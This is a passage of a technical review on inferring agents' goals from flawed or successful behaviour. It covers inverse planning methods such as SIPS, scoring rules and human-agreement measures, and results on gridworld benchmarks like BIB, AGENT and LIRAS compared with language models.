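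Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried a method adapted from Ramírez and Geffner. For each goal, it compares the shortest plan with the shortest plan that includes everything the agent has done so far. The more extra steps the second plan needs, the less probable the method makes that goal. When the agent gets stuck, no such second plan exists. In this example, the method then gives each gem a probability of one third, although it had ruled out the red one earlier. In another failure, it chooses the yellow gem because that is the only one the agent can still collect.

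The accuracy tests added two more puzzles. In Taxi, a taxi must carry a passenger across a small grid, and in Intrusion Detection, an attacker combines different attacks on up to ten servers. The table below pools optimal and suboptimal trajectories and compares SIPS with an "oracle" version of the Boltzmann observer, which was given the test trajectories in advance and used them to decide which states to compute values for. Without them, the Boltzmann observer did no better than chance on the gem puzzle and Intrusion Detection, even after 250,000 rounds of computation.

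| Puzzle | SIPS: true goal ranked first after ¼, ½ and ¾ of the steps | Oracle: the same | Probability of true goal after ¾ of the steps (SIPS / oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 0.53, 0.56, 0.67 | 0.42, 0.44, 0.86 | 0.62 / 0.81 |
| Doors, Keys and Gems (3 goals) | 0.74, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.44, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.61 / 0.42 |
| Block Words (5 goals) | 0.78, 0.84, 0.91 | 0.73, 0.80, 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.45 |
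| Intrusion Detection (20 goals) | 0.65, 0.87, 0.87 | 0.94, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.53 |

The oracle ranks the true goal first more often than SIPS by the three-quarter mark in every puzzle, and from the first quarter in Intrusion Detection. SIPS does better early on in the other three puzzles, and by the end it gives the true goal a higher probability than the oracle does in every puzzle except Taxi. Because the oracle tends to pick the right goal but give it a much lower probability, which method scores better depends on whether the tester measures ranking or probability.

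The method adapted from Ramírez and Geffner did even better on rankings. At the three-quarter mark of the suboptimal trajectories, it ranked the true goal first 83% of the time in the gem puzzle and every time in the other three domains. SIPS did so 70% of the time in the gem puzzle, 67% in Taxi, 97% in Block Words and 80% in Intrusion Detection. But the adapted method sometimes needed 30 times as much computing, and some of its successes were very narrow. Halfway through the suboptimal Taxi trajectories, it ranked the true goal first every time but gave it an average probability of only 0.35.

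These results hardly test the case for modelling bad plans, so they don't contradict it. Most of the puzzles don't allow irreversible failures, as stated in the supplement, and the tests used SIPS without rejuvenation. The results show that a simpler method can be a very good yardstick when the agent makes detours but can still succeed. A tester who wants a yardstick for real failures should look at the failed trajectories separately.

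The most useful check used human trajectories. Three-quarters of the way through, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of them in the gem puzzle and 73% in Block Words, well above chance. It scored 73% and 87%, respectively, on trajectories from its own planner. The assumed planner therefore seems close enough to human planning to be useful in both puzzles, at least for attempts that succeed.

### What the yardstick takes for granted

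SIPS receives information that a human or a language model has to work out: the exact rules in PDDL, a complete description of every state and a short list of goals. A language model may score below SIPS because it misread the maze, so a lower score alone doesn't show that it is worse at inferring goals.

The suboptimal trajectories in the table came from the same planner that SIPS assumes, with the same settings. When the observer's model matches the source of the behaviour exactly, the exact posterior is the best answer any observer can give on average. SIPS can fall short of it because it only approximates the posterior with a few dozen particles. For human trajectories, even the exact posterior may not be the best answer, because its accuracy depends on how well the assumed theory of planning describes people.

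Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested what happens when the observer's theory of the agent is wrong. In the gem puzzle, they generated agents that examined an average of 8 states. An observer that assumed the right budget ranked the true goal first 73% of the time, while one that assumed an average of 38 states did so 53% of the time. When the agents examined 19 states on average, assuming 38 cut the score from 80% to 60%. In Block Words, being wrong about which states the agent finds promising cut the score from 77% to 33%. The other mismatches did less harm, but drops of this size are enough to change how a language model compares with the observer.

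### Working out how far the agent looks ahead

Instead of assuming a budget, an observer can try to infer it along with the goal. Jacob and colleagues do this by treating the budget as one more unknown:

P(action | goal) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | goal, budget)

The sum runs over all the budgets the agent might have. Planning separately for each one would be slow, but many planning algorithms improve their answer as they go, so a search that runs for 20 steps also produces the answers for all the shorter budgets.

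Jacob and colleagues first tried this on mazes with five exits, where the observer had to learn how much an agent valued each exit. Five simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The method recovered these depths almost perfectly, and it predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new positions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model did worse than a blind guess among four directions, which would be right about 25% of the time, so it seems to have made wrong inferences from these agents' behaviour. However, the agents were simulated using the method's own model, and Jacob and colleagues present the mazes as a demonstration under ideal conditions.

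Their evidence from people is more modest. In chess, their method predicted 44.2% of human moves when it inferred a separate range of search budgets for players of each strength. The best existing approach, which adjusts how the search explores instead of how long it runs, predicted 43.8%. As expected, the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. But because everyone in a chess game wants to win, these results show only that an observer can estimate how much someone plans when it already knows the goal, which is easier than inferring both.

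*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers what drivers fail to pay attention to. The method recovered the biases of simulated drivers in road scenes taken from real recordings, but it also assumed that the drivers' rewards were known.

Inferring both an agent's goal and how it plans makes the answer less certain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who want the same thing but care about the future to different degrees. When the observer doesn't know how far ahead each expert looks, more reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, an agent that ignores a distant gem may not want it, or may not have looked that far. There is also a proof that behaviour alone cannot determine both what an agent wants and how it plans, so any standard for judging an observer's answer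 has to assume something about planning.

A tester can reduce the ambiguity by choosing the puzzle well. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for environments in which an agent's behaviour reveals as much as possible about how it plans. An observer can't learn an agent's planning depth from a maze in which shallow and deep planners take the same route. If their routes diverge early, the observer can estimate the depth first and use that estimate when the agent's goal is in doubt.

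### Goals that nobody has listed

The yardstick's other large advantage is a fixed list of goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues removed the list in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. They told 100 people that the agent in Block Words might be spelling any English word of three to eight letters. Between 145 and 807 words were possible, depending on the blocks. Each person watched 8 of the 16 scenarios, typing in guesses and deleting those that no longer seemed likely.

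The researchers extended SIPS to cope with this. After each move, a simple model of English spelling suggests words that would complete the letters the agent has stacked. SIPS then calculates how well each word explains all the moves so far, and keeps only the better ones. If the agent puts I on top of N and K, "pink" is a natural suggestion. If the agent then puts T on top of the P it would need next, the spelling model on its own would still suggest "pink", because the letters "ink" are still there, but the word is now a poor explanation of the moves.

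This version also combines the two theories of planning. The agent picks actions with the Boltzmann formula, but uses rough estimates of each action's value from a limited search instead of the true values.

The researchers measured how far each method's probabilities overlapped with people's, on a scale where 1 means identical. The extended SIPS scored 0.33 to 0.36, depending on how many guesses it kept. An exact calculation over every possible word scored 0.31, and the spelling model alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. Two halves of the human group overlapped at only 0.44, so people differed a lot. The gaps between the methods are small. The clearest evidence that people do more than complete words comes from scenarios like "pink", where both people and SIPS were considerably more accurate than the spelling model.

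Without the list, the task was also much harder. The extended SIPS gave the true word an average probability between 0.15 and 0.18, whereas the 2020 version, with five words to choose from, had given it 0.83 by the halfway point. The comparison is rough because some of the new scenarios were designed to mislead and the average includes early guesses. Still, a score from a five-word test is weak evidence of how an observer would do without the list.

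The scenarios designed to mislead also show that a human-like answer can differ from a correct one. In one, the first few moves suggested "atom" or "custom", and both people and the extended SIPS kept favouring those words for too long. The exact calculation spread its probabilities more widely. Comparing a language model with the human answers therefore tests whether it reasons like a person, and comparing it with the exact calculation tests whether it reasons well. None of the four kinds of scenario involved an agent that made mistakes, so the method still needs testing on failed attempts with an open list of goals.

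More recent systems use language models to suggest the goals. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes 20 hypotheses about a colleague's taste in food, and the system updates their probabilities as the colleague chooses where to eat. The paper notes that eating at the only restaurant in town is not evidence of what someone likes. A likelihood handles such cases correctly, whereas simple association would infer a preference.

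*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a robot that helps someone cook. A language model suggests dishes that fit what the person has said and done, scores them, and drops those that no longer fit. When the robot is unsure enough to justify an interruption, it asks a question, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled. The system made fewer mistakes than versions that used only speech or only actions. But the language model scores each dish's fit directly, without modelling how a fallible cook would plan for it.

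*AutoToM* (2025) keeps the structure of inverse planning but uses a language model to estimate each probability. This lets it handle situations for which nobody has written the rules, but makes it a poor standard for judging other language models. If its language model and the one being tested make the same mistake about how people plan, they will give the same wrong answer.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) avoids that problem by using a planner to calculate the likelihood. It represents what a person was trying to show a robot as a short computer program, which can describe an open-ended range of goals. It then scores each program with a robot planner that can fall short in both choosing steps and carrying out movements. A tester could likewise have a language model suggest possible goals and a planner calculate how well each one explains the attempt.

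## Asking for the answer and scoring it

Once the demonstrations are ready, the tester has to decide what counts as a good answer, what form it should take, when to ask for it and how to score it. Each choice can change which observer scores highest.

### What to compare the answer with

The tester can compare an answer with the agent's true goal, with the average answer people give, or with the posterior of an ideal observer. These often agree by the end of a demonstration but may differ early on. In the successful detour from the first section, an agent that wants the blue gem begins by picking up a key. SIPS favours the yellow gem at this point and switches to blue only when the agent turns back for a second key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that people's answers changed in almost the same way (r = 0.99). An observer that answered "blue" at the first key would match the true goal, even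 though the evidence at that point favoured yellow.

People and the ideal observer can also disagree, as they did over "atom" and "custom" in the open-ended version of Block Words.

Scoring answers against the true goal is still fair if the test has many demonstrations and misleading openings appear about as often as the agent's way of planning would produce them. The ideal observer then loses points on a few demonstrations but has the best average score. A designer making 16 demonstrations by hand may be tempted to choose mostly ones with misleading openings, and a careful observer can then score below a lucky one.

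In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) compared models only with people's average ratings, arguing that probabilistic social judgements have no correct answer. That is reasonable for a question like how much a student likes a food truck. But in a gem puzzle the tester usually knows the goal, and can report how well a model's answers match both the goal and people's average ratings.

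### When people disagree with the label

Many benchmarks rely on labels that nobody has checked against a group of people's answers. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people answer questions from nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, moral judgement and everyday social reasoning. People answered on sliders from 1 to 100, then rated their confidence on another slider. On average across the nine benchmarks, they agreed with the label 69.7% of the time.

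Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions and 82% on BigToM, a set of stories about what characters believe and do. It fell to 53% on ambiguous social stories, though that figure comes from only 120 answers. It was lowest, at 45%, for judging whether a remark is supportive. The paper calls this below chance, but the task has three options, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. In an earlier version of the study, with 240 people and ten benchmarks, 27% of the items had labels that fewer than half the participants agreed with.

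In one item about a goal, Jan searches the house because she is scared that a robber could be there, and the reader has to say why she did this. The label is "was afraid of criminals", so a model that picked "be safe" would lose the point, even though most participants also gave high ratings to "be safe" and "secure".

The sliders also showed that many people hold views between the extremes, often confidently, so a rating of 60 need not mean that someone is unsure. On some items people split into two confident groups. If half are certain of the red gem and half of the yellow one, the average is the same as if everyone were undecided. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the whole spread of answers and each person's degree of doubt.

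Their percentages have little bearing on gem puzzles, where the label is the goal the designer gave the agent, but they matter more for stories and videos of accidents, where the label is somebody's guess.

### The form of the answer

| Form | What it hides |
|---|---|
| One choice | How sure the observer is, and which goal came second |
| Ranked list | How far apart the goals are |
| Probabilities | Whether the observer would act on the numbers it gives |
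| Free text | Whether two differently worded answers name the same goal, which a grader has to decide |
| An act of help | Whether an observer that fails to help misread the goal or did not know what to do |

Some answer formats fall between these. Alanqary and colleagues let people tick several goals and divided the probability equally among them. "I don't know" counted as an equal split over all the goals. Someone who thought red was twice as likely as yellow had to either tick only red, which counted as 100% red, or tick both, which counted as 50% each.

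In the gem puzzles of Ying, Truong and colleagues, people rated each of four gems from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to add up to 100%. This allows finer answers, but someone who rates every gem 90 and someone who rates every gem 10 both end up with 25% for each gem. The researchers excluded 13 participants who gave high ratings to all the options. Those participants may have been careless, but someone who could not tell might answer the same way.

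Free-text questions can also be ambiguous, because an agent on its way to a gem wants the key too. An observer who answers "the key" halfway through may have understood the plan but interpreted the question differently from the tester. Ying and colleagues distinguish disagreement over what the question means from disagreement over what the evidence shows. Asking which gem the agent ultimately wants removes most of the ambiguity in the question.

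An observer can help an agent without correctly inferring its goal. For example, if unlocking a door brings two gems within reach, unlocking it helps the agent whichever gem it wants.

### When to ask

A question at the end tests goal inference only if the agent has failed, and even then the answer is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose two observers both give the red gem a probability of 40% at the end of a failed demonstration. One had it at 80% just before the agent wasted its key, so it took the mistake as evidence against red. The other had it at 40% all along and learned nothing from the mistake. Only asking both before and after the mistake shows how each observer interpreted it. A third question a few steps later checks whether the answer lasts.

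Alanqary and colleagues paused the gem animations at chosen points and the Block Words animations after every two actions (picking up a block and putting it down). The accuracy figures for SIPS come from fixed points a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Fixed points make it easier to compare puzzles, but they fall before the mistake in some demonstrations and after it in others, so the average obscures the mistake's effect. For failures, it is better to time the questions relative to the mistake.

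Answers to questions about the same demonstration tend to be right or wrong together, so asking ten questions about each of 16 demonstrations provides much less evidence than running 160 separate tests.

### Counting right answers

Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions on which the observer ranks the true goal first. It needs a rule for ties. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, follow the usual practice in goal recognition and count an answer as correct if the true goal is anywhere in the set of goals tied for first place. Because this favours observers that return many goals, they also report the spread, which is the average size of the set, and the precision. If S is the set returned on a problem, g* is the true goal, and [g* ∈ S] is 1 when the set contains the true goal and 0 otherwise, then

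accuracy = average of [g* ∈ S]

spread = average of |S|

precision = average of [g* ∈ S] / |S|

Suppose there are 15 candidate goals, and an observer is counted as right when the true goal is among those it returns. Without using any information about the agent, an observer that returns five goals at random is right a third of the time, while one that returns a single random goal is right one time in 15. Both have the same precision, because a third divided by five is one in 15. An observer that always returns all 15 goals has an accuracy of 100%, but its precision is also one in 15. In effect, precision is the top-1 accuracy an observer would have if it picked one of its returned goals at random.

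A low spread usually means that the observer has narrowed its answer to a few goals or one, but an empty answer also lowers the spread because it counts as a set of size zero. One small model in the study gave empty answers so often that its average spread was mostly below one. The number of ties also depends on rounding, so a language model that answers in steps of 0.05 will produce more ties than an algorithm that calculates to ten decimal places.

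### Scoring probabilities

The simplest score for a set of probabilities is the average probability given to the true goal, but it rewards exaggerated confidence. Suppose an observer believes there is a 70% chance that the goal is red and a 30% chance that it is yellow. Reporting those probabilities gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while claiming to be certain of red gives 0.70.

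Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if reporting one's actual belief gives a better expected score than any other report. The two best-known examples are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Written as penalties, so that lower is better, they are

Brier = Σ (p(g) − o(g))²

logarithmic = −ln p(g*)

Here p(g) is the probability the observer gives to goal g, and o(g) is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others. The sum runs over all the goals. With the same 70% belief in red, the expected results are:

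| Report | Probability on true goal (higher is better) | Brier (lower is better) | Logarithmic (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% red, 30% yellow | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 100% red | 0.70 | 0.60 | Infinite |

*Scoring Rules*, a chapter of online notes on forecasting, multiplies out the brackets to explain why the Brier score works. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, the score becomes 2p(g*) − 1 − Σ p(g)². The first term rewards probability on the true goal, and the last subtracts more as the observer concentrates its probability on a single goal.

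The flaw also matters in experiments with people. Alanqary and colleagues paid participants in proportion to the probability they put on the true goal. Participants who thought two gems equally likely earned the same on average whether they ticked both or only one, and those with a slight preference earned more on average by ticking only their favourite. Ticking both made the payment more predictable, but this was a fairly weak incentive to report uncertainty.

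Among forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). The Brier score is easier to use with language models, because giving the true goal a probability of zero even once makes the logarithmic penalty infinite. A tester who prefers the logarithmic score has to set a minimum probability, such as 0.01, and report it, since the minimum chosen can change the ranking.

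Raw scores from different puzzles are hard to compare. An observer that gives every goal the same probability has a Brier score of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of goals, which is 0.67 for three gems and 0.95 for 20 attacks. Weather forecasters deal with this by calculating a skill score:

skill = (observer's score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

Blind guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1 when the equal split is the reference. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when built on a proper score. This one is proper because the equal split has the same Brier score whichever goal is true.

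### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers usually compare observers with people by correlation. If m is the model's probability for a goal at some moment and h is the human average, with m̄ and h̄ as their means, then

r = Σ (m − m̄)(h − h̄) / √(Σ (m − m̄)² × Σ (h − h̄)²)

A model's answers can correlate highly with people's even when the model ranks a different goal first. Suppose people give red 50%, yellow 45% and blue 5%, while a model gives red 45%, yellow 50% and blue 5%. The correlation is 0.98, mostly because both give blue a low probability, but the model's first choice is yellow. The correlation can also be high when the disagreement is larger. In the detour above, the oracle Boltzmann observer still gave the yellow gem a high probability after the agent had turned back, yet its correlation with people over the whole trajectory was 0.80.

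Correlation also ignores how confident the answers are. If people's answers are 80%, 10% and 10%, and a model's are 38%, 31% and 31%, the correlation is exactly 1. Ying and colleagues suggest measures that compare whole distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ h × ln(h / m), where h is the people's probability for each option and m is the model's. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is 0.37 for this model and 0.005 for the one that swapped red and yellow. They also mention the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. It suits slider ratings better than gems, because gems have no natural order.

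Human averages are noisy, so researchers often split the participants into two halves and correlate the halves' averages. A model can exceed this correlation, although many treat it as a ceiling. In a two-player gem puzzle, Ying, Truong and colleagues found a split-half correlation of 0.73, while OpenAI's o3 correlated with people at 0.81. This doesn't show that o3 matches people better than they match each other, because each half contains only about ten people, while o3 was compared with the steadier average of all the participants.

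The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction, estimates the reliability of the full group's average as 2r / (1 + r), where r is the split-half correlation. If 0.73 is the uncorrected figure, the reliability is 0.84. A model that predicted the underlying human average perfectly would then correlate with the measured one at √0.84, or about 0.92, which would leave more room for improvement above 0.81 than the split-half figure implies.

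### Asking a language model

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Ying, Truong and colleagues averaged three answers from each model they used for comparison. They set the temperature to 1, which leaves a good deal of randomness in the output. Single answers varied much more than these averages and matched people less well.

Averaging a model's answers improves its Brier score (lower is better) even if the model gets no better at inferring goals. Suppose the true goal is red, and the model answers 100% red the first time and 100% yellow the second. The two answers score 0 and 2, which average 1, but the averaged answer of 50% each scores 0.5. Testers should therefore average the same number of answers for every model, and also report the single-answer score, since users normally see only one answer.

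The order of the candidate goals can also affect the answer. Gusmão and colleagues report that GPT-4o tended to favour the first goal on the list and that all four models they tested neglected goals in the middle. They noticed this when reading the models' explanations and did not test it by changing the order, so the size of the effect is unknown. A tester can measure it by rotating the list until every goal has appeared in every position.

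Gusmão and colleagues asked the models for probabilities first and reasoning afterwards, so that the reasoning could not influence the probabilities. This probably affected the models unequally. GPT-4o wrote about 900 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, while GPT-OSS-20B produced between 6,800 and 11,200. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's output was presumably reasoning before the final answer, which the required format did not prevent. Comparing the two models therefore partly compares answering immediately with reasoning first. The researchers leave asking for reasoning before probabilities to future work.

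The prompt also did not mention that the record of actions had gaps. Qwen 3.5, another of the models, sometimes rejected the sequence as impossible and refused to continue, and GPT-OSS-20B once gave every goal the same probability because the actions seemed to break the rules. Failed demonstrations carry a similar risk. An observer that isn't told the agent can make mistakes may reasonably assume it doesn't make any, while one that is told may start looking for them. Testing with and without this warning shows how much the score depends on it.

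People in these experiments took a tutorial and had to pass comprehension questions before their answers counted. Asking a language model the same questions would show whether it understood that a key works only once, which a wrong answer about the gem alone cannot show.

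## Gridworld suites and how models score on them

Infants cannot give ratings, so psychologists measure how long they look at an event. They tend to look longer at events they did not expect. Two suites of short videos, both from 2021, test machines in a similar way. The system watches an agent behave consistently, then sees alternative endings and has to identify the more surprising one. The system never names a goal, but the right choice depends on what the agent wants and how the agent usually moves.

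### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses animations of simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. In one task, an agent moves eight times to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. In the expected ending, the agent goes to the same object in its new position. In the unexpected ending, it follows its old path to the other object. The unexpected ending looks more like the earlier videos, so an observer that has learned only a location will expect the wrong ending.

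A neural network's surprise is its largest error in predicting what happens next at any point in the video. The network scores a point when this error is larger for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, so guessing gives 50%.

Other tasks test whether the observer ties a preference to a particular agent, whether it understands that an agent will settle for another object when walls enclose its favourite, and whether it expects an agent to fetch a key only when it needs one. According to the appendix to *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, each task has 1,000 episodes with two endings each. Another 28,000 training episodes show only expected behaviour, in simpler scenes. A network can learn about navigation from some training episodes and about preferences from others, but it has to combine the two in the test.

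The items on irrational agents come closest to flawed behaviour. A rational agent walks round a barrier to reach an object, while an irrational agent follows the same curved path with no barrier there. Later, both take an inefficient path, which should surprise an observer when the rational agent does it but not when the irrational one does. In this report's terms, these are suboptimal demonstrations, because the agent always reaches the object. The goal is also never in doubt, so the items test whether the observer has learned how the agent moves, not whether it can infer the goal despite a detour.

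Gandhi and colleagues tested three small neural networks, two that predicted the agent's next move and one that predicted the next frame of the video. All three were very good at recognising that a rational agent takes short routes. But they also predicted short routes for agents that had not taken them before, and two of the three scored close to chance on the irrational agents. They did no better on preferences. Two networks predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object in about 70% of trials, whatever it had chosen before. The third learned where the chosen object had been instead of which object it was, and scored 26.3%.

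Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, got close to a perfect score with inverse planning. Their observer starts out unsure of each agent's preferences and of its efficiency, β, which plays the same role as α in the Boltzmann formula. It updates both over the eight videos. After eight direct walks, the estimate of β is high and a pointless detour forces the observer to revise it sharply. After eight detours, another one changes very little. The observer then rates the ending as

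plausibility = p(goal) × p(efficiency) × p(movement)

The first two factors fall when the observer has to revise its estimate of the goal or the agent's efficiency, and the third falls when a movement was improbable under the whole model. Because the factors multiply, one large surprise is enough to make an ending implausible.

This method had advantages over the early networks. It read the positions of the objects directly, though a variant that worked them out from 3D images did about as well. The researchers also tuned the plausibility ratings on synthetic examples. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023), in *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, say those examples resembled the test set. They left the Bayesian method's results out of their own comparison because of its strong assumptions and tailored measure of surprise. Leaving them out seems fair when comparing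 learning methods, but these objections matter less to someone who only wants a good standard to measure other systems against.

Their own network, IRENE, represents each frame as a graph of objects and spatial relations, which it also takes from the data files instead of the pixels.

| Task | Three early networks (%) | IRENE (%) | Bayesian model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for an object | 26.3 to 48.3 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
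| Preferences of different agents | 48.2 to 50.3 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Favourite object out of reach | 74.0 to 81.6 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Familiar path that is now inefficient | 92.8 to 99.2 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Irrational agent | 50.1 to 73.8 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Key needed only if a barrier blocks the object | 47.1 to 62.9 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

IRENE scored 85.7% on telling rational agents from irrational ones, but a model can score well on this task without having learned what a rational agent does. When Bortoletto and colleagues reduced the network to use only the relations between neighbouring objects, the score rose to 99.7%. The same reduced version scored 31.7% on the task where a familiar path has become inefficient, which means that in most pairs it rated the efficient route as more surprising.

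The Bayesian model's 96.6% also needs careful interpretation, because the model can detect that an irrational agent is inefficient without representing why. A Boltzmann agent with a low β wanders at random, whereas the irrational agents in the videos curve neatly around barriers that aren't there.

It isn't even clear how infants interpret these agents. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom, with 47 to 49 infants per task in the main experiment. The infants looked reliably longer at the unexpected ending in only two of the six tasks, one where an agent went to a new object and one where a previously efficient agent took an inefficient path. When the agent had been inefficient from the start, looking times for efficient and inefficient endings did not differ reliably. But the infants' responses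 to the two kinds of agent did not differ reliably either, so the experiment doesn't show whether they had adjusted their expectations for the inefficient agent.

Earlier infant studies disagree on the same point. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that infants may fall back on expecting efficiency when the test scene contains a new obstacle. They also compared the infants' looking times with the three early networks' surprise scores. A hypothetical observer that was never surprised matched the infants better than any of the networks did. The benchmark's answer key is a reasonable reading of earlier research, but for most tasks it isn't a record of how infants respond to these videos.

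### AGENT, where some agents give up

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) uses 3D animations with walls, ramps, platforms and gaps to jump over. Its 8,400 videos are arranged into 3,360 trials, of which 960 are for testing. The trials cover preferences, efficient movement, obstacles hidden from the observer, and trade-offs between how much an agent likes something and how hard it is to get.

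Unlike the other suite, AGENT came with ratings from adults. Shu and colleagues asked 300 people to rate the endings of 240 test trials from 0 ("not at all surprising") to 100, with ten people per trial. The average rating was higher for the surprising ending in every trial, and individual raters scored that ending higher 91% of the time.

In the trade-off videos, an agent climbs a medium wall to reach one object but gives up at the highest wall. For a second object, it climbs a low wall but gives up at a medium one. The observer has to infer which object the agent prefers from the effort it was willing to make, without having seen it choose between them. Both objects then appear together, and the observer should be surprised if the agent goes to the one it values less.

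If the object was the agent's goal, the videos in which the agent gives up count as failed demonstrations under the definition used here. But the agent stops because the object isn't worth the climb, not because it made a mistake, so an observer that assumes perfect planning can explain its behaviour. An agent that misjudged the wall and fell off halfway would be a different test.

Shu and colleagues compared a neural network, ToMnet-G, with an inverse planner called BIPaCK. The planner recreates each scene in a physics simulator and works out the path that gives the agent the most reward for the least effort. It scores an observed path Γ by its distance D from the planned path Γ̂:

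P(Γ) ∝ exp(−0.2 × D(Γ, Γ̂))

The planner tries different rewards and costs, favours those that fit the earlier videos, and rates an ending as more surprising the further it is from the predicted path.

When trained on every kind of trial, the network scored 90% and the planner 96%, both using exact object positions. The researchers then held back one type of trial per scenario from training and tested on that type. The network fell to 65% overall and 48% on the trade-offs, while the planner scored 94% on both. The network got only 5% of pairs right on one held-back type, in which the surprising agent moved straight through a wall.

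In some of the preference trials, the network had learned that whenever one object was harder to reach in the test video, the agent went to the other. It could therefore predict the ending from the obstacles without using the agent's earlier choices. A suite built from simple rules needs held-out trial types like these, because a model can score highly on familiar types by learning the designer's habits. AGENT has been used less than it deserves, partly for practical reasons. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to test IRENE on it in 2023 but could not reproduce the original method without its code.

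### Turning a picture into a planning problem

All the networks described so far were small and trained for one suite, so their failures are not evidence about large language models. Ying and colleagues tested both kinds of reasoning on the same grids. Their system, LIRAS (Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis), uses a vision-language model to write down the puzzle and an inverse planner to solve it.

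The vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first reads the instructions and writes the rules in PDDL, including the object types and the actions the agent can take. It then describes the agent's possible goals, what the agent can see, and the penalty each action might carry. It converts each frame of the animation into a PDDL state, reading one grid cell at a time, and LIRAS compares successive states to recover the agent's moves. If the generated code doesn't run, the system tries again.

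An inference engine built on SIPS then lists every combination of goals, beliefs, rewards and costs that the description allows, and calculates how probable the agent's moves are under each one. It calculates these probabilities with the Boltzmann formula, estimating the value of each action from the lowest-cost route to the goal.

The test has 235 animations. In the 78 food-truck puzzles, a student crosses a campus to buy lunch but cannot see all the trucks, which may have moved. The observer infers which truck the student likes and what the student expected to find. In the 47 astronaut puzzles, an astronaut crosses coloured patches of alien ground on the way to a space station and may stop for care packages. The observer works out how tiring each kind of ground is and how much the astronaut values each package. Both sets come from earlier psychology experiments, and Ying and colleagues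 used the published averages of people's answers.

The other 110 animations extend the puzzle with doors, keys and gems. In the basic version, each key opens one door of its own colour. Three variants keep the same animations but change the written rules, so that a door needs two keys, a key can open any number of doors, or a key opens only doors of a different colour. In another version, two players work together to get a gem for one of them. Twenty people answered questions about each version.

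The table gives the correlation between each observer's answers and the human averages. "No engine" means that Gemini wrote the rules and the scene as LIRAS requires, but then estimated the probabilities itself.

| What the observer infers | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 | LIRAS, no engine | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
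| Astronaut: rewards | 0.11 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut: costs | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Gems: basic rules | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Gems: two keys per door | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gems: inverted colours | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.74 |
| Gems: two players | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

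LIRAS is the steadiest of the five, never falling below 0.74. GPT-4o and plain Gemini do badly almost everywhere outside the basic gem puzzle, and their written reasoning contains many factual errors about the scene. They do badly partly because they misperceive what is shown. Asked to narrate an animation in which the player walks up and then turns right, Gemini described the player moving down one square and back up. A low correlation from these models is therefore poor evidence that they can't infer goals.

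The version without the engine was meant to separate reading the scene from reasoning about it. It beat plain Gemini on six of the nine measures, scoring 0.53 against 0.11 with two players, so the paper is a little harsh in describing it as no better. It still fell far short of the full system. Writing the puzzle down helped Gemini somewhat, but most of the full system's gain came from having a planner calculate the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether a stronger model, such as o3, would also need the planner if given a reliable description of the scene.

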